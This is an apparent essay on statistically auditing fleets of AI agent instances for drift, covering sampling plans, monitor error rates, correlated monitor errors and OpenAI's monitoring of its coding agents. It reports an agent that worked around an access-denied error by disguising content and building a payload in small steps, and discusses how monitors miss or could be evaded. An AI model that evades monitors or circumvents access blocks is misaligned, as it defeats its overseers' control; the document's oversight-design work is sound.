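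A drifted instance that is inspected still has a 22% chance of going undetected. This is acceptable because the audit only has to establish that drift exists, and detecting any other drifted instance would also establish that. An auditor who wanted to clear particular instances, for example before giving them access to payments, would have to read far more interactions from each.

The best *m* rises slowly with the work needed to open an instance. It is about 10 if opening takes as much work as one read, 28 if it takes as much as ten reads, and 158 if it takes as much as a thousand.

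Nobody has measured the prevalence, but it has no effect on the best *m*, because it changes the number of instances needed by the same factor for every *m*. The expression rate, also unmeasured, does matter. If the true rate were 0.5% instead of 2%, the best *m* would be about 170. An auditor who had planned for 2%, and so read 75 interactions from each of 3,840 instances, would have a detection probability of 70% instead of 95%. When in doubt, it is better to read somewhat more than the calculated number, because the extra reading adds only a little to the cost of the audit and reading too few can greatly reduce the chance of detection. An auditor can also adjust *m* during the audit by reading more interactions only from instances where something looks odd.

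Instances with little traffic need separate treatment. If an instance has handled only 20 interactions in the month, reading all of them gives a 33% chance of seeing drift that affects 2% of interactions. The auditor can improve on that only by waiting for more traffic or sending probes.

The best plan requires reading 288,000 interactions. That is only a small share of the month's traffic (less than 0.3%), but at a minute each, one person would need 4,800 hours to read them, so a monitor would have to do most of the reading.

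### Herds and animals

In the 1990s, vets solved the equivalent problem of how many herds to visit and how many animals to test in each. Infections tend to cluster, so a disease may be in very few herds but infect many of the animals in them, and a survey team has to pay for the trip to a farm before it can test any animals. Herds correspond to instances, animals to interactions, and the share of infected animals in an infected herd to the expression rate.

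Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, dealt with a single herd of known size and an imperfect test. If *y* infected animals happen to be in the sample, a test of sensitivity *Se* misses all of them with probability (1 − *Se*)ʸ. Averaging this over the possible values of *y* gives the chance that the survey finds nothing:

*P*(no positives) = Σ *P*(*y*) × (1 − *Se*)ʸ.

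Here *P*(*y*) is the probability of drawing exactly *y* infected animals without replacement, so it accounts for herd size. The formula assumes that the test never flags a healthy animal. Kopacka justifies this by arguing that the authorities will check any positive result with further tests, because it has serious economic consequences.

In a second paper that year, Cameron and Baldock extended the method to a whole region. They treated the inspection of a herd as a single test, whose *herd sensitivity* is the chance of finding at least one infected animal in an infected herd. The planner calculates herd sensitivity with the formula above, then uses the same formula with herds in place of animals and herd sensitivity in place of *Se*. For an AI fleet, the counterpart of herd sensitivity is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ, as in the calculation for the example fleet.

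Kopacka also takes costs into account. In an example with simulated data resembling Austria's 15,287 sheep holdings, visiting a herd costs 30 and testing an animal costs 7. The design prevalence is 0.2% of herds, with a fifth of the animals infected in each infected herd. The cheapest plan with a fixed number of animals per herd tests five animals in each of 1,830 herds and costs about 110,000. Its average herd sensitivity is 77%, so here too the cheapest survey would miss a good many of the infected herds it visits.

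These methods are still in use. Suresh, Ashwini and colleagues (2026) used Cameron and Baldock's formulas in *A meta-analysis-guided sampling plan* to plan 34,975 samples from 2,018 Indian villages, covering 14 diseases.

Swedish authorities used such a plan to find out how common a sheep-adapted type of salmonella was on farms, after it had turned up at slaughterhouses. Sörén, Lindblad and colleagues (2015), in *Changes in the risk management of Salmonella enterica subspecies diarizonae*, started from a register of 16,478 herds. They chose a design prevalence of 1% of herds and a detection probability of 95%, and planned to collect enough droppings on each farm for a herd sensitivity of 95%. They calculated that they needed 315 herds, close to the 316 given by the rule of three, 3/(0.01 × 0.95).

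The team wrote to 474 farmers because it expected many not to reply, and got usable samples from 244 herds, of which 57 were positive. After adjusting for herd size, the researchers estimated the prevalence at 17.6%, which implied about 2,700 infected herds in Sweden. Ordinary surveillance, which relied largely on post-mortem examinations, had been finding one or two a year. At the true prevalence, a sample of about 17 herds would have been enough to detect the infection, so 244 were more than enough to detect it and also allowed a decent estimate of prevalence. The authorities then concluded that this salmonella was nearly harmless to people and stopped ordering control measures on infected farms.

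The survey detected the infection easily because the true prevalence was far above the design prevalence. Participation was voluntary and anonymous, and nearly half of the chosen farmers sent nothing. At a prevalence of 17.6%, the missing responses hardly affected detection, but they would have mattered a lot if the infection had been confined to a few farms whose owners preferred not to know about it.

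Other animal surveys show the danger of planning with a single overall prevalence. European rules require bluetongue surveys that can detect an infection rate of 5%, but don't specify whether this refers to herds or animals. According to *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* (Casey-Bryars, Tratalos et al., 2025), a French programme that considered only the overall rate among animals may have missed the virus when it was present between 2013 and 2015. The programme's designers later took herds into account. The Irish plan sets separate levels of 5% of herds and 30% of the animals in them. Farm visits are expensive, so the team tried to keep the number of herds low and settled on 62, with nine animals from each.

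The plan for deer in *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* sets a target for each area as well as an overall one. It calls for testing 30 animals from each of 100 areas, a total of 3,000, which it says is enough to detect an overall prevalence of 0.1% with 95% confidence. By the rule of three, this is correct if infected deer are scattered evenly across the country. But if the disease is present in 1% of areas and infects 10% of the deer there, which is also 0.1% overall, the survey has only about a 62% chance of detecting it, because the 100 areas sampled will often include no infected area.

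An auditor who plans only with the fleet's overall rate of visible drift, one interaction in 50,000, risks the same mistake. That rate would be the same if one instance in 50,000 showed drift in every interaction. The example fleet would then contain two drifted instances, and an auditor who took 50 interactions from each of 4,700 instances would have only a 9% chance of finding at least one.

### Why more reads add little to an estimate

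To estimate how many instances have drifted, the auditor needs to find many examples of drift. Reading more interactions from the same instances is a poor way to find them, because interactions from one instance resemble each other. Each additional one adds less information than an interaction from an instance not yet inspected.

The standard measure of this loss is the *design effect*, which Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives as

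*D* = 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*.

Here *b* is the number of animals tested in each herd, or of interactions read from each instance. The *intracluster correlation* *ρ* is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between herds. It is zero if herds do not differ, and one if all the animals in a herd always give the same result. A sample is only as informative as an independent sample *D* times smaller.

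In the example fleet, *ρ* is about 0.02, because drift is rare and even a drifted instance usually behaves normally. With 150 reads from each instance, this gives a design effect of about 4, so the 472,000 interactions in that audit estimate the fleet's overall rate of visible drift about as precisely as 119,000 taken from separate instances. However much an auditor reads from 3,000 instances, the estimate can't be more precise than one from 3,000/*ρ*, or 150,000, independent interactions.

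The limit is even tighter if the auditor wants to estimate prevalence, because reading more from each instance doesn't change how many drifted instances the sample happens to contain. An average sample of 3,000 instances contains three drifted ones. The auditor can expect to recognise 2.85 of them by reading 150 interactions from each instance, and all three by reading the month's entire record, which is about six times as much.

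Only inspecting more instances will make the prevalence estimate more precise. Stevenson's formula gives a sample of 545 cattle for estimating the prevalence of a disease that affects 15% of animals to within a fifth of the true value, with 95% confidence. For a prevalence of 0.1% in the example fleet, the same precision with ideal inspection requires about 49,000 instances, almost half the fleet. An estimate within half of the true value takes about 13,300, still four and a half times as many as detection requires.

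AI benchmarks provide direct evidence of the same effect. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, had a small language model solve school mathematics problems generated from templates, and compared ways of choosing 100 of them. When each problem came from a different template, the standard deviation of the model's score across selections was 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, so those 100 problems were about as informative as eight from different templates.

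The correlation was high in that test, about 0.74, because a model that can solve one version of a problem can usually solve the others. It was only 0.037 for programming tasks grouped by code repository, which is closer to the value in the example fleet, and less information was lost. There, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Qiu also found that the textbook formula could be wrong by 13% to 35%, mainly because the benchmarks had few templates and repositories to draw from. An auditor who samples 3% or 4% of a large fleet needn't worry much about correcting for this.

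Having a monitor judge the same interaction repeatedly helps even less than having it read more interactions from the same instance. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven language models judge each answer in a set ten times. On the main part of their test, the ten judgements gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a model that misjudges an answer once tends to misjudge it again. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways of allocating a fixed number of model calls. Making every call three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that used the calls on new items first.

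The design effect applies to estimates and is unsuited to planning for detection. Kaur warns that it is only an approximation when the aim is to bound a rare event. Multiplying the minimum of 150,000 reads by the design effect for *m* = 50 gives almost 300,000 interactions, whereas the two-stage calculation, which already accounts for clustering, gives 235,000.

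## Missed cases, false alarms and the human review they consume

In the cheapest audit of the example fleet, a monitor has to do most of the reading, and monitors make mistakes. The third premise of the argument for a modest audit is that the check recognises drift, and two numbers describe how well it does so. *Sensitivity* is the chance that the check flags a bad case, and *specificity* is the chance that it passes a good one. When sensitivity is low, the check misses drift, and when specificity is low, people have to sort out false alarms.

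Accuracy, the share of all cases a check gets right, is a poor measure of a monitor when drift is rare. In the example fleet, a monitor that never flagged anything would be correct on about 99.9% of instances. An OpenAI paper, *monitoring monitorability*, therefore multiplies sensitivity by specificity, which gives such a monitor a score of zero. This product can still mislead when drift is rare. A check with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity scores about the same as one with 79.3% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, but it raises ten times as many false alarms.

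### From flagged interactions to flagged instances

A monitor judges interactions, but the operator wants a verdict on each instance. Suppose the monitor flags 80% of the interactions in which the unwanted behaviour shows and passes 99.9% of the others. A drifted instance shows the behaviour in 2% of its interactions, so the monitor flags a share

*f* = 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 1.7%

of everything that instance does. For a healthy instance, which lapses in 0.1% of its interactions, *f* is 0.18%.

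If the monitor reads *m* interactions and the auditor flags the instance after *k* or more flagged interactions, the chance of flagging the instance is

1 − Σ C(*m*, *j*) × *fʲ* × (1 − *f*)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* = 0 to *k* − 1,

where C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* interactions from *m*. With the drifted instance's *f*, this is the instance-level sensitivity. With the healthy instance's *f*, it is the false-alarm rate, or one minus the specificity. The table gives both for 250 interactions per instance, and the last column assumes that the auditor screens the whole example fleet.

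| Flagged interactions needed (*k*) | Drifted instances flagged | Healthy instances flagged | Share of flagged instances that have drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 36% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 93% | 7.5% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 80% | 1.1% | 7% |
| 4 | 61% | 0.12% | 34% |
| 5 | 42% | 0.01% | 80% |

The first row would be unacceptable even with a perfect monitor, which would still flag 22% of healthy instances at the first sighting because healthy instances sometimes lapse. Those flags would correctly identify lapses, but in instances that had not drifted.

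Vets set *k* in the same way. In *Epidemiological situation of bovine and bubaline tuberculosis in the state of Pará*, Oliveira, Oliveira and colleagues (2024) tested cattle and buffalo with a skin test that had 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity. They wanted to pass at least 90% of healthy farms. If 20 animals are tested, a healthy farm has a 90% chance of no false positives, so one positive animal was enough to classify the farm as infected. With 40 animals that chance drops to 82%, so the team required two positive animals on large farms.

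In the region with the least disease, 21 of 6,749 animals tested positive, on 11 of 355 farms. If the test's specificity had been 99.5%, as the planners assumed, false positives alone should have produced about 34 positive animals. Its specificity was probably higher, but it's impossible to tell from the counts how many of the 11 farms were infected.

### What missed cases cost

An audit that only has to detect drift can make up for misses with a larger sample. If *Se* is the instance-level sensitivity, the rule of three becomes

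*n* = 3 / (*π* × *Se*),

so a sensitivity of 0.8 raises the required sample by a quarter. In the example fleet it goes from 2,950 instances to about 3,690.

Misses at the level of the interaction cost less, because a drifted instance usually gives the monitor more than one chance. In the plan with 75 reads per instance, a monitor that misses a fifth of sightings lowers the chance of recognising a drifted instance from 78% to 70%. The auditor then needs about 4,280 instances instead of 3,840, or 11% more. (Both calculations leave false alarms aside.)

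All of this assumes that the monitor misses sightings at random. A monitor could also average 80% sensitivity by always recognising four kinds of drift and never recognising a fifth. If the fleet has drifted in the fifth way, an auditor who inspected all 100,000 instances would still find nothing. If the fleet has only one kind of drift, and each of the five is equally likely, a sample of 3,690 instances has a detection probability of about 78%, and a larger sample cannot raise this above 80%.

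Sensitivity is likely to be uneven in this way in practice. Transluce's judges, for example, had trouble with omissions. An auditor who knows only a monitor's average sensitivity can't tell whether a larger sample would help.

### Why most flags are wrong

With *k* = 3, the instance-level sensitivity is about 0.8 and the specificity about 0.99. At these rounded rates, screening the whole example fleet flags 80 of the 100 drifted instances and 999 of the 99,900 healthy ones. Only about 7% of the flags are correct, because there are 999 healthy instances for every drifted one.

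Before the check, the odds that a given instance had drifted were 1 to 999. The check flags 80% of drifted instances and 1% of the rest, so a flag multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.01 = 80, raising them to 80 to 999, or about 12.5 false alarms for each drifted instance flagged. If a person needs an hour to settle each flagged instance, finding one drifted instance takes more than 13 hours of review on average.

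False alarms also affect an audit meant only to detect whether drift exists. A sample of 3,690 instances from a fleet with rare drift produces about 40 flags, of which three are true and 37 are false. The same sample from a fleet with no drift would produce about 37, give or take six. The number of flags hardly distinguishes the two fleets, so somebody has to examine the flagged instances.

Reviewers also miss cases. If they recognise 90% of the drifted instances that reach them, the sensitivity of the whole procedure is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the sample must grow to about 4,100.

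An auditor who is short of reviewers can require more flags per instance and sample more instances. With *k* = 5, the sensitivity is only 42%, so the sample must grow to about 7,040 instances. Reviewers then examine fewer than four flagged instances instead of 40. The monitor reads almost twice as much, which is worthwhile wherever machine reading takes few resources.

### Why a second monitor may add little

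Passing every flagged instance to a second monitor with the same sensitivity and specificity also reduces the reviewers' work. If the second monitor's errors are independent of the first's, it confirms 64 of the 80 true flags and about 10 of the 999 false ones. The share of flags that are correct then rises from 7% to 86%.

Two monitors err independently if the second is no more likely than usual to err on an instance that the first misjudged. Two similar models probably don't meet this condition. For example, an instance that tests its own company's security may spend all day on harmless work that looks like an attack. If that work misleads the first monitor, it could also mislead the second, which reads the same record.

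For two monitors with the same error rate *e*, and a correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the chance that the second repeats an error of the first is

*e* + *ρ*(1 − *e*).

Here, *e* is 0.01 for false alarms and 0.2 for misses. The results below assume the same correlation for both.

| Correlation between errors | Drifted instances flagged by both | Healthy instances flagged by both | Share of joint flags that are right |
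|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 10 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 66 | 109 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 69 | 307 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 72 | 504 | 12% |
| 1 | 80 | 999 | 7% |

If two monitors each wrongly flag 1% of healthy instances, a correlation of 0.1 between their errors multiplies the false alarms raised by both by about eleven. Independent errors would coincide on only 0.01% of healthy instances, so even a slight tendency to err on the same ones accounts for most of the overlap.

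Measured correlations between language models are much higher than 0.1. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three developers' models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Excluding questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made no real difference. For human forecasters, the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting is a different task from flagging, and one of the models, GPT-4o, is now dated, so 0.77 is only weak evidence of the correlation between two current monitors.

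Choosing better models may make shared errors more common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they are more accurate overall or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more alike as models become more capable, and that question difficulty explained little of this trend.

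*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that monitors often come from the same developer as the agents they watch. This is less serious for drift as defined here, because the drift comes from an instance's own memory, which the monitor doesn't have. The monitor and the agent may still share a poor sense of what counts as suspicious.

People are a better second check if they judge separately, though that too needs measuring. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic software experiment in which teams working independently made correlated mistakes, and a theoretical model that attributes such mistakes to inputs that are hard for everyone. It also warns that reviewers can easily lose their independence from the machine if the review is badly organised. For instance, a reviewer who reads the monitor's explanation before the transcript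 may adopt it.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

A developer with enough computing power can monitor everything instead of sampling instances. OpenAI described such a system for its internal coding agents in March 2026. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of its end. It assigned the session a category and a severity level, and passed suspicious cases to people.

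The system covered at least 99.9% of internal coding traffic. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports an outside estimate that coverage of OpenAI's internal agents overall was lower, at 75% to 94% of traffic from the company's strongest models. Over five months the monitor scanned tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of these were deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is meant for conduct such as coherent scheming.

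In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried to get around it by disguising suspicious content and building a payload in small steps, none of which looked alarming alone. A check of individual steps could easily have missed this, but the monitor had access to the whole conversation.

OpenAI's monitor produced a thousand alerts in five months, or about seven a day, which a small team can handle. With a specificity of 99%, it would have produced 100,000 false alerts over ten million sessions. It must therefore pass nearly all harmless sessions, at least at the severity levels that reach people. The alert count doesn't show how many harmful sessions it misses.

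The absence of top-severity alerts is weaker evidence than one might expect from tens of millions of sessions. If the monitor catches a top-severity case with probability *s*, and misses are independent, it would miss all of 3/*s* cases about 5% of the time. With *s* = 1%, there could have been 300 cases. The number of sessions doesn't affect this calculation because the monitor reads all of them, so only its sensitivity matters.

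OpenAI's main evidence on sensitivity was that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. A monitor that caught every blatant case but only one subtle case in ten would then still flag everything employees reported. The evidence is also weak if there are few reports. Even if the monitor flagged all 30 of 30 reported cases, it could still miss almost 10% of blatant cases.

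A similar objection was that nobody had shown how the monitor handles attacks designed to evade it. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system argued in response that the model itself would have to devise such an attack, and that current models reason openly enough for the monitor to notice the planning. The researcher added that testing the monitor with deliberate attacks was a high priority.

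This answer is reasonable for deliberate evasion, but it is less convincing now. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that by October the company was saying its advanced models had gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. The answer also doesn't cover innocent drift. An office assistant that approves a supplier's invoices because of an old note has no plan to conceal, and its reasoning may look like routine work. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic.

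### What full coverage leaves to people

If a monitor checked every interaction in the example fleet, it would flag about 6,000 a day, of which 57 would come from drifted instances. At five minutes per flagged interaction, human reviewers would need 500 hours a day to check them all.

Grouping the flags by instance helps greatly, at least in theory. Over a month, a drifted instance receives 17 flags on average and a healthy one fewer than two. If the operator reviewed only instances with ten or more flags, they would review about 97 of the hundred drifted instances and two healthy ones.

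This result depends on false alarms falling at random across the fleet, and they probably don't. If one healthy instance in a hundred does legitimate work that sets off the monitor 2% of the time, almost all of those 999 instances will also pass ten flags. The operator will again have a list on which only about 9% of the instances have drifted, and reading more traffic from the same instances won't shorten it.

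False alarms prevent OpenAI from keeping urgent staff alerts on around the clock for all its traffic in its expanded system of October 2026, Diario TI reports. Only alerts from the training of its most advanced models can wake staff at night, and urgent alerts are off for internal coding traffic.

The same system also uses random sampling. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a first layer of light classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, so that more intensive checks can focus on what they flag. A language model in the next layer also reviews a random 5% of the traffic the classifiers don't flag. Internal coding traffic skips the classifiers and goes straight to the language model. Diario TI reports that OpenAI includes the random share because it is still assessing whether the classifiers can detect unfamiliar kinds of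 misbehaviour.

### Measuring what a monitor misses

Auditors can measure a monitor's sensitivity by *seeding*, which means planting cases known to be bad and counting how many the monitor flags. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, takes real records of coding agents and inserts failures from a library of more than 40 types. An auditor of the example fleet could test the instance-level rule the same way, by replacing 2% of the interactions in a healthy instance's record with ones that show drift.

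A single estimate of a monitor's sensitivity requires few seeded cases. If the monitor flags all of 59 seeded cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that its sensitivity to such cases is at least 95%. Estimating a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points requires 246 cases. Separate estimates for 40 types of failure would require almost 10,000, which is practical if software generates the cases and only the monitor processes them.

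The seeds should go through the whole procedure, including human review. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks pass the later filters and reach a reviewer. If a monitor flags 90% of seeds, the filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 90% of the seeds they see, the overall sensitivity is only about 65%. Reviewers must not know which cases are seeds, because they would read them more carefully than usual.

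Seeding measures sensitivity only to failures someone has thought of, and artificial cases may be easier to detect than real ones. OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on a test with sabotaged code changes, but the company said the test was easier than real use in several respects. The method in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* may produce more realistic seeds. Auditing agents vary tasks and environments until a model misbehaves, and OpenAI can then check whether its safeguards detect the misbehavior.

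To find failures that nobody has anticipated, people have to read a random sample of the interactions the monitor passed. This takes far more work because missed cases are rare. In the example fleet, drifted and healthy instances together show the unwanted behaviour about 102,000 times a month. A monitor with 80% sensitivity misses about 20,000 of these, or one in every 4,900 interactions it passes.

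| Method | Purpose | Cases to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Seeding | Show at least 95% sensitivity to one kind of drift, if the monitor misses none | 59 |
| Seeding | Estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within five points | 246 |
| Sampling passed interactions | Find three missed sightings on average | 14,700 |
| Sampling passed instances | Have a 95% chance of finding one of the 20 drifted instances missed | 13,800 |

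The last row assumes an ideal inspection of each instance. At 150 interactions per instance, this would require more than two million reads, too many for people to do.

A smaller sample of passed instances can still give a lower bound on the monitor's sensitivity. If reviewers inspect about 2,920 of them and find no drift, the auditor can be 95% confident that the monitor missed fewer than 100 drifted instances. If the monitor also has 80 confirmed finds, its sensitivity is then at least 80/180, or 44%. This bound is weak, but it covers every kind of drift that the reviewers could recognise, including kinds that nobody thought to seed.

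Reviewers can find more problems with the same amount of review by using a signal that the monitor ignores. OpenAI found that ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain problems. Such conversations are a good place to look for missed cases, but adding them to the random sample would make the estimated miss rate too high.

An operator can have another language model read the passed cases, as OpenAI does with its random 5%. In the example fleet, 5% would be about 165,000 interactions a day, far too many for people to read. But if the second model has the same blind spots as the first, it will pass the same cases, and the operator will underestimate the miss rate. A light classifier that reads internal activity and a reviewer that reads text may make fairly different mistakes, but OpenAI has published no detection rates for either. People have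 to read some of the cases that both have passed to check for a shared blind spot.

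## Why fleet averages miss a drifted minority

Human review is expensive, so an operator may prefer to track a measure that needs no reviewers, such as the share of all interactions in which the unwanted behaviour occurs. That share should rise if instances are drifting. In the example fleet, this pooled check performs poorly even with a perfect monitor. The calculations below assume such a monitor, which flags the behaviour whenever it occurs and flags nothing else. A flag still does not prove drift, because healthy instances lapse in 0.1% of their interactions.

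### How far drift moves the average

Without drift, the fleet's 100 million monthly interactions would produce about 100,000 flags, a rate of 0.1%. With 100 drifted instances, they would produce about 101,900 flags, which raises the rate by 0.0019 percentage points to 0.1019%.

Detecting a rise this small takes about 30 million interactions, compared with 150,000 when every sighting counted as proof of drift. Over 30 million interactions, a healthy fleet produces 30,000 flags on average and the drifted fleet 30,570, while chance typically moves either number by about 173. If the auditor raises the alarm at 30,285, halfway between the two, the check is wrong 5% of the time for either fleet. Thirty million interactions are nine days of the fleet's entire traffic, and an auditor who sampled only some of the instances would need even more because of the design effect.

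An operator whose monitor reads all traffic already has the 30 million. After a full month, the extra 1,900 flags are well above the chance variation of about 316. But the operator can't tell whether drift caused them, because a rise in the healthy rate from 0.1% to 0.1019%, a relative change of about 2%, would produce the same total. The rate could rise that much if users asked for slightly different things that month, or if the monitor's specificity slipped from 99.9% to 99.898%. The healthy rate could also fall by 2% and cancel the effect of drift. More data would make the average more precise but wouldn't show which of these had happened.

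### Sorting the same data by instance

The problem almost disappears if the operator groups the flags by instance, as in the earlier example of full monitoring. With a perfect monitor, a healthy instance averages one flag a month and a drifted one averages 20, so a list of every instance with ten or more flags in a month will usually contain 99 or 100 drifted instances. The chance that even one of the 99,900 healthy instances will be on the list is about 1%.

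A 2% change in the healthy rate hardly matters now, because it raises the expected number of healthy instances on the list from 0.011 to 0.013, while drift adds about 99 instances. Sorting requires no extra reading, but the logs must record which instance produced each interaction. A real list would still include some healthy instances whose legitimate work sets off the monitor. The auditor can reduce that problem by comparing each instance's flag count with the number expected for its kind of work.

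Sorting works because each instance has a lot of data. If the monitor reads only ten interactions from each, a healthy instance averages 0.01 flags and a drifted one 0.2. About 995 healthy instances and 18 drifted ones get at least one flag. Only four or five healthy instances and one or two drifted ones get at least two. The next table shows how the two groups separate again as the monitor reads more interactions.

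| Interactions read per instance | Flags expected, healthy | Flags expected, drifted | Flags needed to be listed | Drifted instances listed | Healthy instances listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 10 | 99.5 | 0.01 |

An auditor who reads 100 interactions from each instance, or 10 million in all, can identify 14 drifted instances with almost no false alarms. A pooled check on the same 10 million interactions, with a 5% false alarm rate, would detect the drift only about 60% of the time and would not identify which instances had drifted.

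These numbers also change the earlier advice to spread reads thinly, which assumed that healthy instances never lapse. If they do lapse, the evidence of drift is repeated flags in the same instance. A million reads spread over the whole fleet, ten per instance, reveal almost nothing. Using the same million to read the complete monthly records of 1,000 instances gives a 63% chance of including at least one drifted instance, which would be identifiable by its roughly 20 flags. Reading the complete records of 2,950 instances raises that chance to about 95% and takes a tenth of the reads that the pooled check needs.

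### A model of rare and weak differences

At some read counts between ten and a thousand, drifted instances tend to have more flags than healthy ones, but too few to stand out individually. Statisticians call this problem detecting a *sparse mixture*. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) is the standard treatment. One of its motivating examples is the early detection of a biological attack, when a few places report slightly more symptoms than usual but none looks alarming alone.

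The model gives each instance a score, which is the number of standard deviations by which its flags exceed what a healthy instance would expect. Healthy scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Drifted scores follow the same distribution shifted upwards by a *separation* *μ*. The auditor has to decide between two descriptions of the *N* scores:

- no drift: every score comes from Normal(0, 1);
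- drift: each score comes from Normal(*μ*, 1) with probability *π*, and otherwise from Normal(0, 1).

To study what happens in ever larger fleets, Donoho and Jin write the prevalence and the separation as

*π* = *N*^(−*β*) and *μ* = √(2*r* ln *N*).

A larger *β* means rarer drift, and a larger *r* means drift that is easier to see. In the example fleet, *π* is 1/1,000 and *N* is 100,000, so *β* is 0.6.

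Whether anyone can detect the drift depends on a curve called the *detection boundary*:

- for *β* between 1/2 and 3/4, detection requires *r* > *β* − 1/2;
- for *β* between 3/4 and 1, it requires *r* > (1 − √(1 − *β*))².

Above the boundary, with a suitable test, the chances of a false alarm and of a miss both shrink to zero as the fleet grows. Below it, the two chances add up to nearly 1 even with the best possible test, so the auditor does little better than guessing. The statistician Yuri Ingster first proved this result, according to Donoho and Jin's 2015 review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*.

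For *β* = 0.6 the boundary is *r* = 0.1, which is a separation of about 1.5 standard deviations. Identifying which instances have drifted requires a larger separation. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) gives the boundaries as *r* = *β* for identifying most of them and *r* = (1 + √(1 − *β*))² for identifying all of them without error. In the example fleet these are separations of about 3.7 and 7.8 standard deviations. Between 1.5 and 3.7, an auditor could in theory be sure that some instances had drifted but be unable to tell which.

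### Why averages fail below √N

A fleet average reveals drift only when the drifted instances change the fleet's total score by more than it typically varies by chance. If each score has a standard deviation of 1, the total of *N* independent scores has a standard deviation of √*N*, or about 316 for 100,000 instances. If *k* instances have drifted and each scores *μ* higher on average, they add *k* × *μ* to the total. With many more than 316 drifted instances, this addition exceeds the chance variation even if each instance contributes little. With many fewer, it is too small to distinguish from chance unless *μ* is large, in which case the drifted instances are easy to spot one by one.

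In the complete monthly records, the separation *μ* is large. It is 19, so 100 drifted instances add 1,900 to the total, six times the standard deviation expected from chance. That is why the pooled check could detect the month's extra flags. With a separation of 3, the same 100 instances would add only 300, less than one standard deviation.

Because the limit is √*N*, whether a given prevalence exceeds it depends on the size of the fleet. At 0.1%, a fleet of 10,000 has ten drifted instances, below its limit of 100, while a fleet of ten million has 10,000, above its limit of about 3,200. The crossover at this prevalence is at about a million instances. Averages are therefore better at detecting a fixed percentage of drifted instances in a very large fleet, although the operator still has to know the healthy rate precisely.

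When drifted instances are very rare, checking only the highest score in the fleet is, in theory, as effective as any other test. This *maximum* test reaches the detection boundary when *β* is at least 3/4, which means about 18 or fewer drifted instances in a fleet of 100,000. With so few, the only visible evidence is likely to be one or two extreme scores.

When between 18 and 316 instances have drifted, the best evidence is an excess of moderately high scores, though perhaps none of them is the highest. A maximum test ignores this excess, and an average dilutes it with the scores of all the other instances. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, found the same three ranges in a related problem, testing whether any of many variables affects an outcome. The standard pooled test was essentially optimal at moderate sparsity, and the usual separate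 tests were optimal at extreme sparsity, but in the middle range both were suboptimal and sometimes powerless.

Pearson's chi-squared test adds up squared deviations instead of scores, which gives more weight to high scores but still pools the whole fleet. With 100 drifted instances and a separation of 3, drift would raise the chi-squared total by about two standard deviations. That is a stronger signal than the plain total gives, but still too weak for a reliable alarm.

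### Higher criticism

Donoho and Jin's answer for the middle range is a statistic called *higher criticism*, after a remark by the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is delighted that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed to measure the surplus in standard deviations:

√250 × (11/250 − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ −0.4.

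A value of 2 or more would suggest that the tests together had detected a real effect. A negative value means there were fewer significant results than expected by chance.

Tukey looked at a single cut-off of 5%. Donoho and Jin look at all of them and keep the largest surplus. For each instance, the auditor calculates a *p-value*, the chance that a healthy instance would collect at least as many flags. The auditor then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and computes

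*HC* = max over *i* of √*N* × (*i*/*N* − *p₍ᵢ₎*) / √(*p₍ᵢ₎* × (1 − *p₍ᵢ₎*)),

where *p₍ᵢ₎* is the *i*-th smallest. The fraction *i*/*N* is the share of instances with a p-value at least that small, and *p₍ᵢ₎* is the share that chance would produce.

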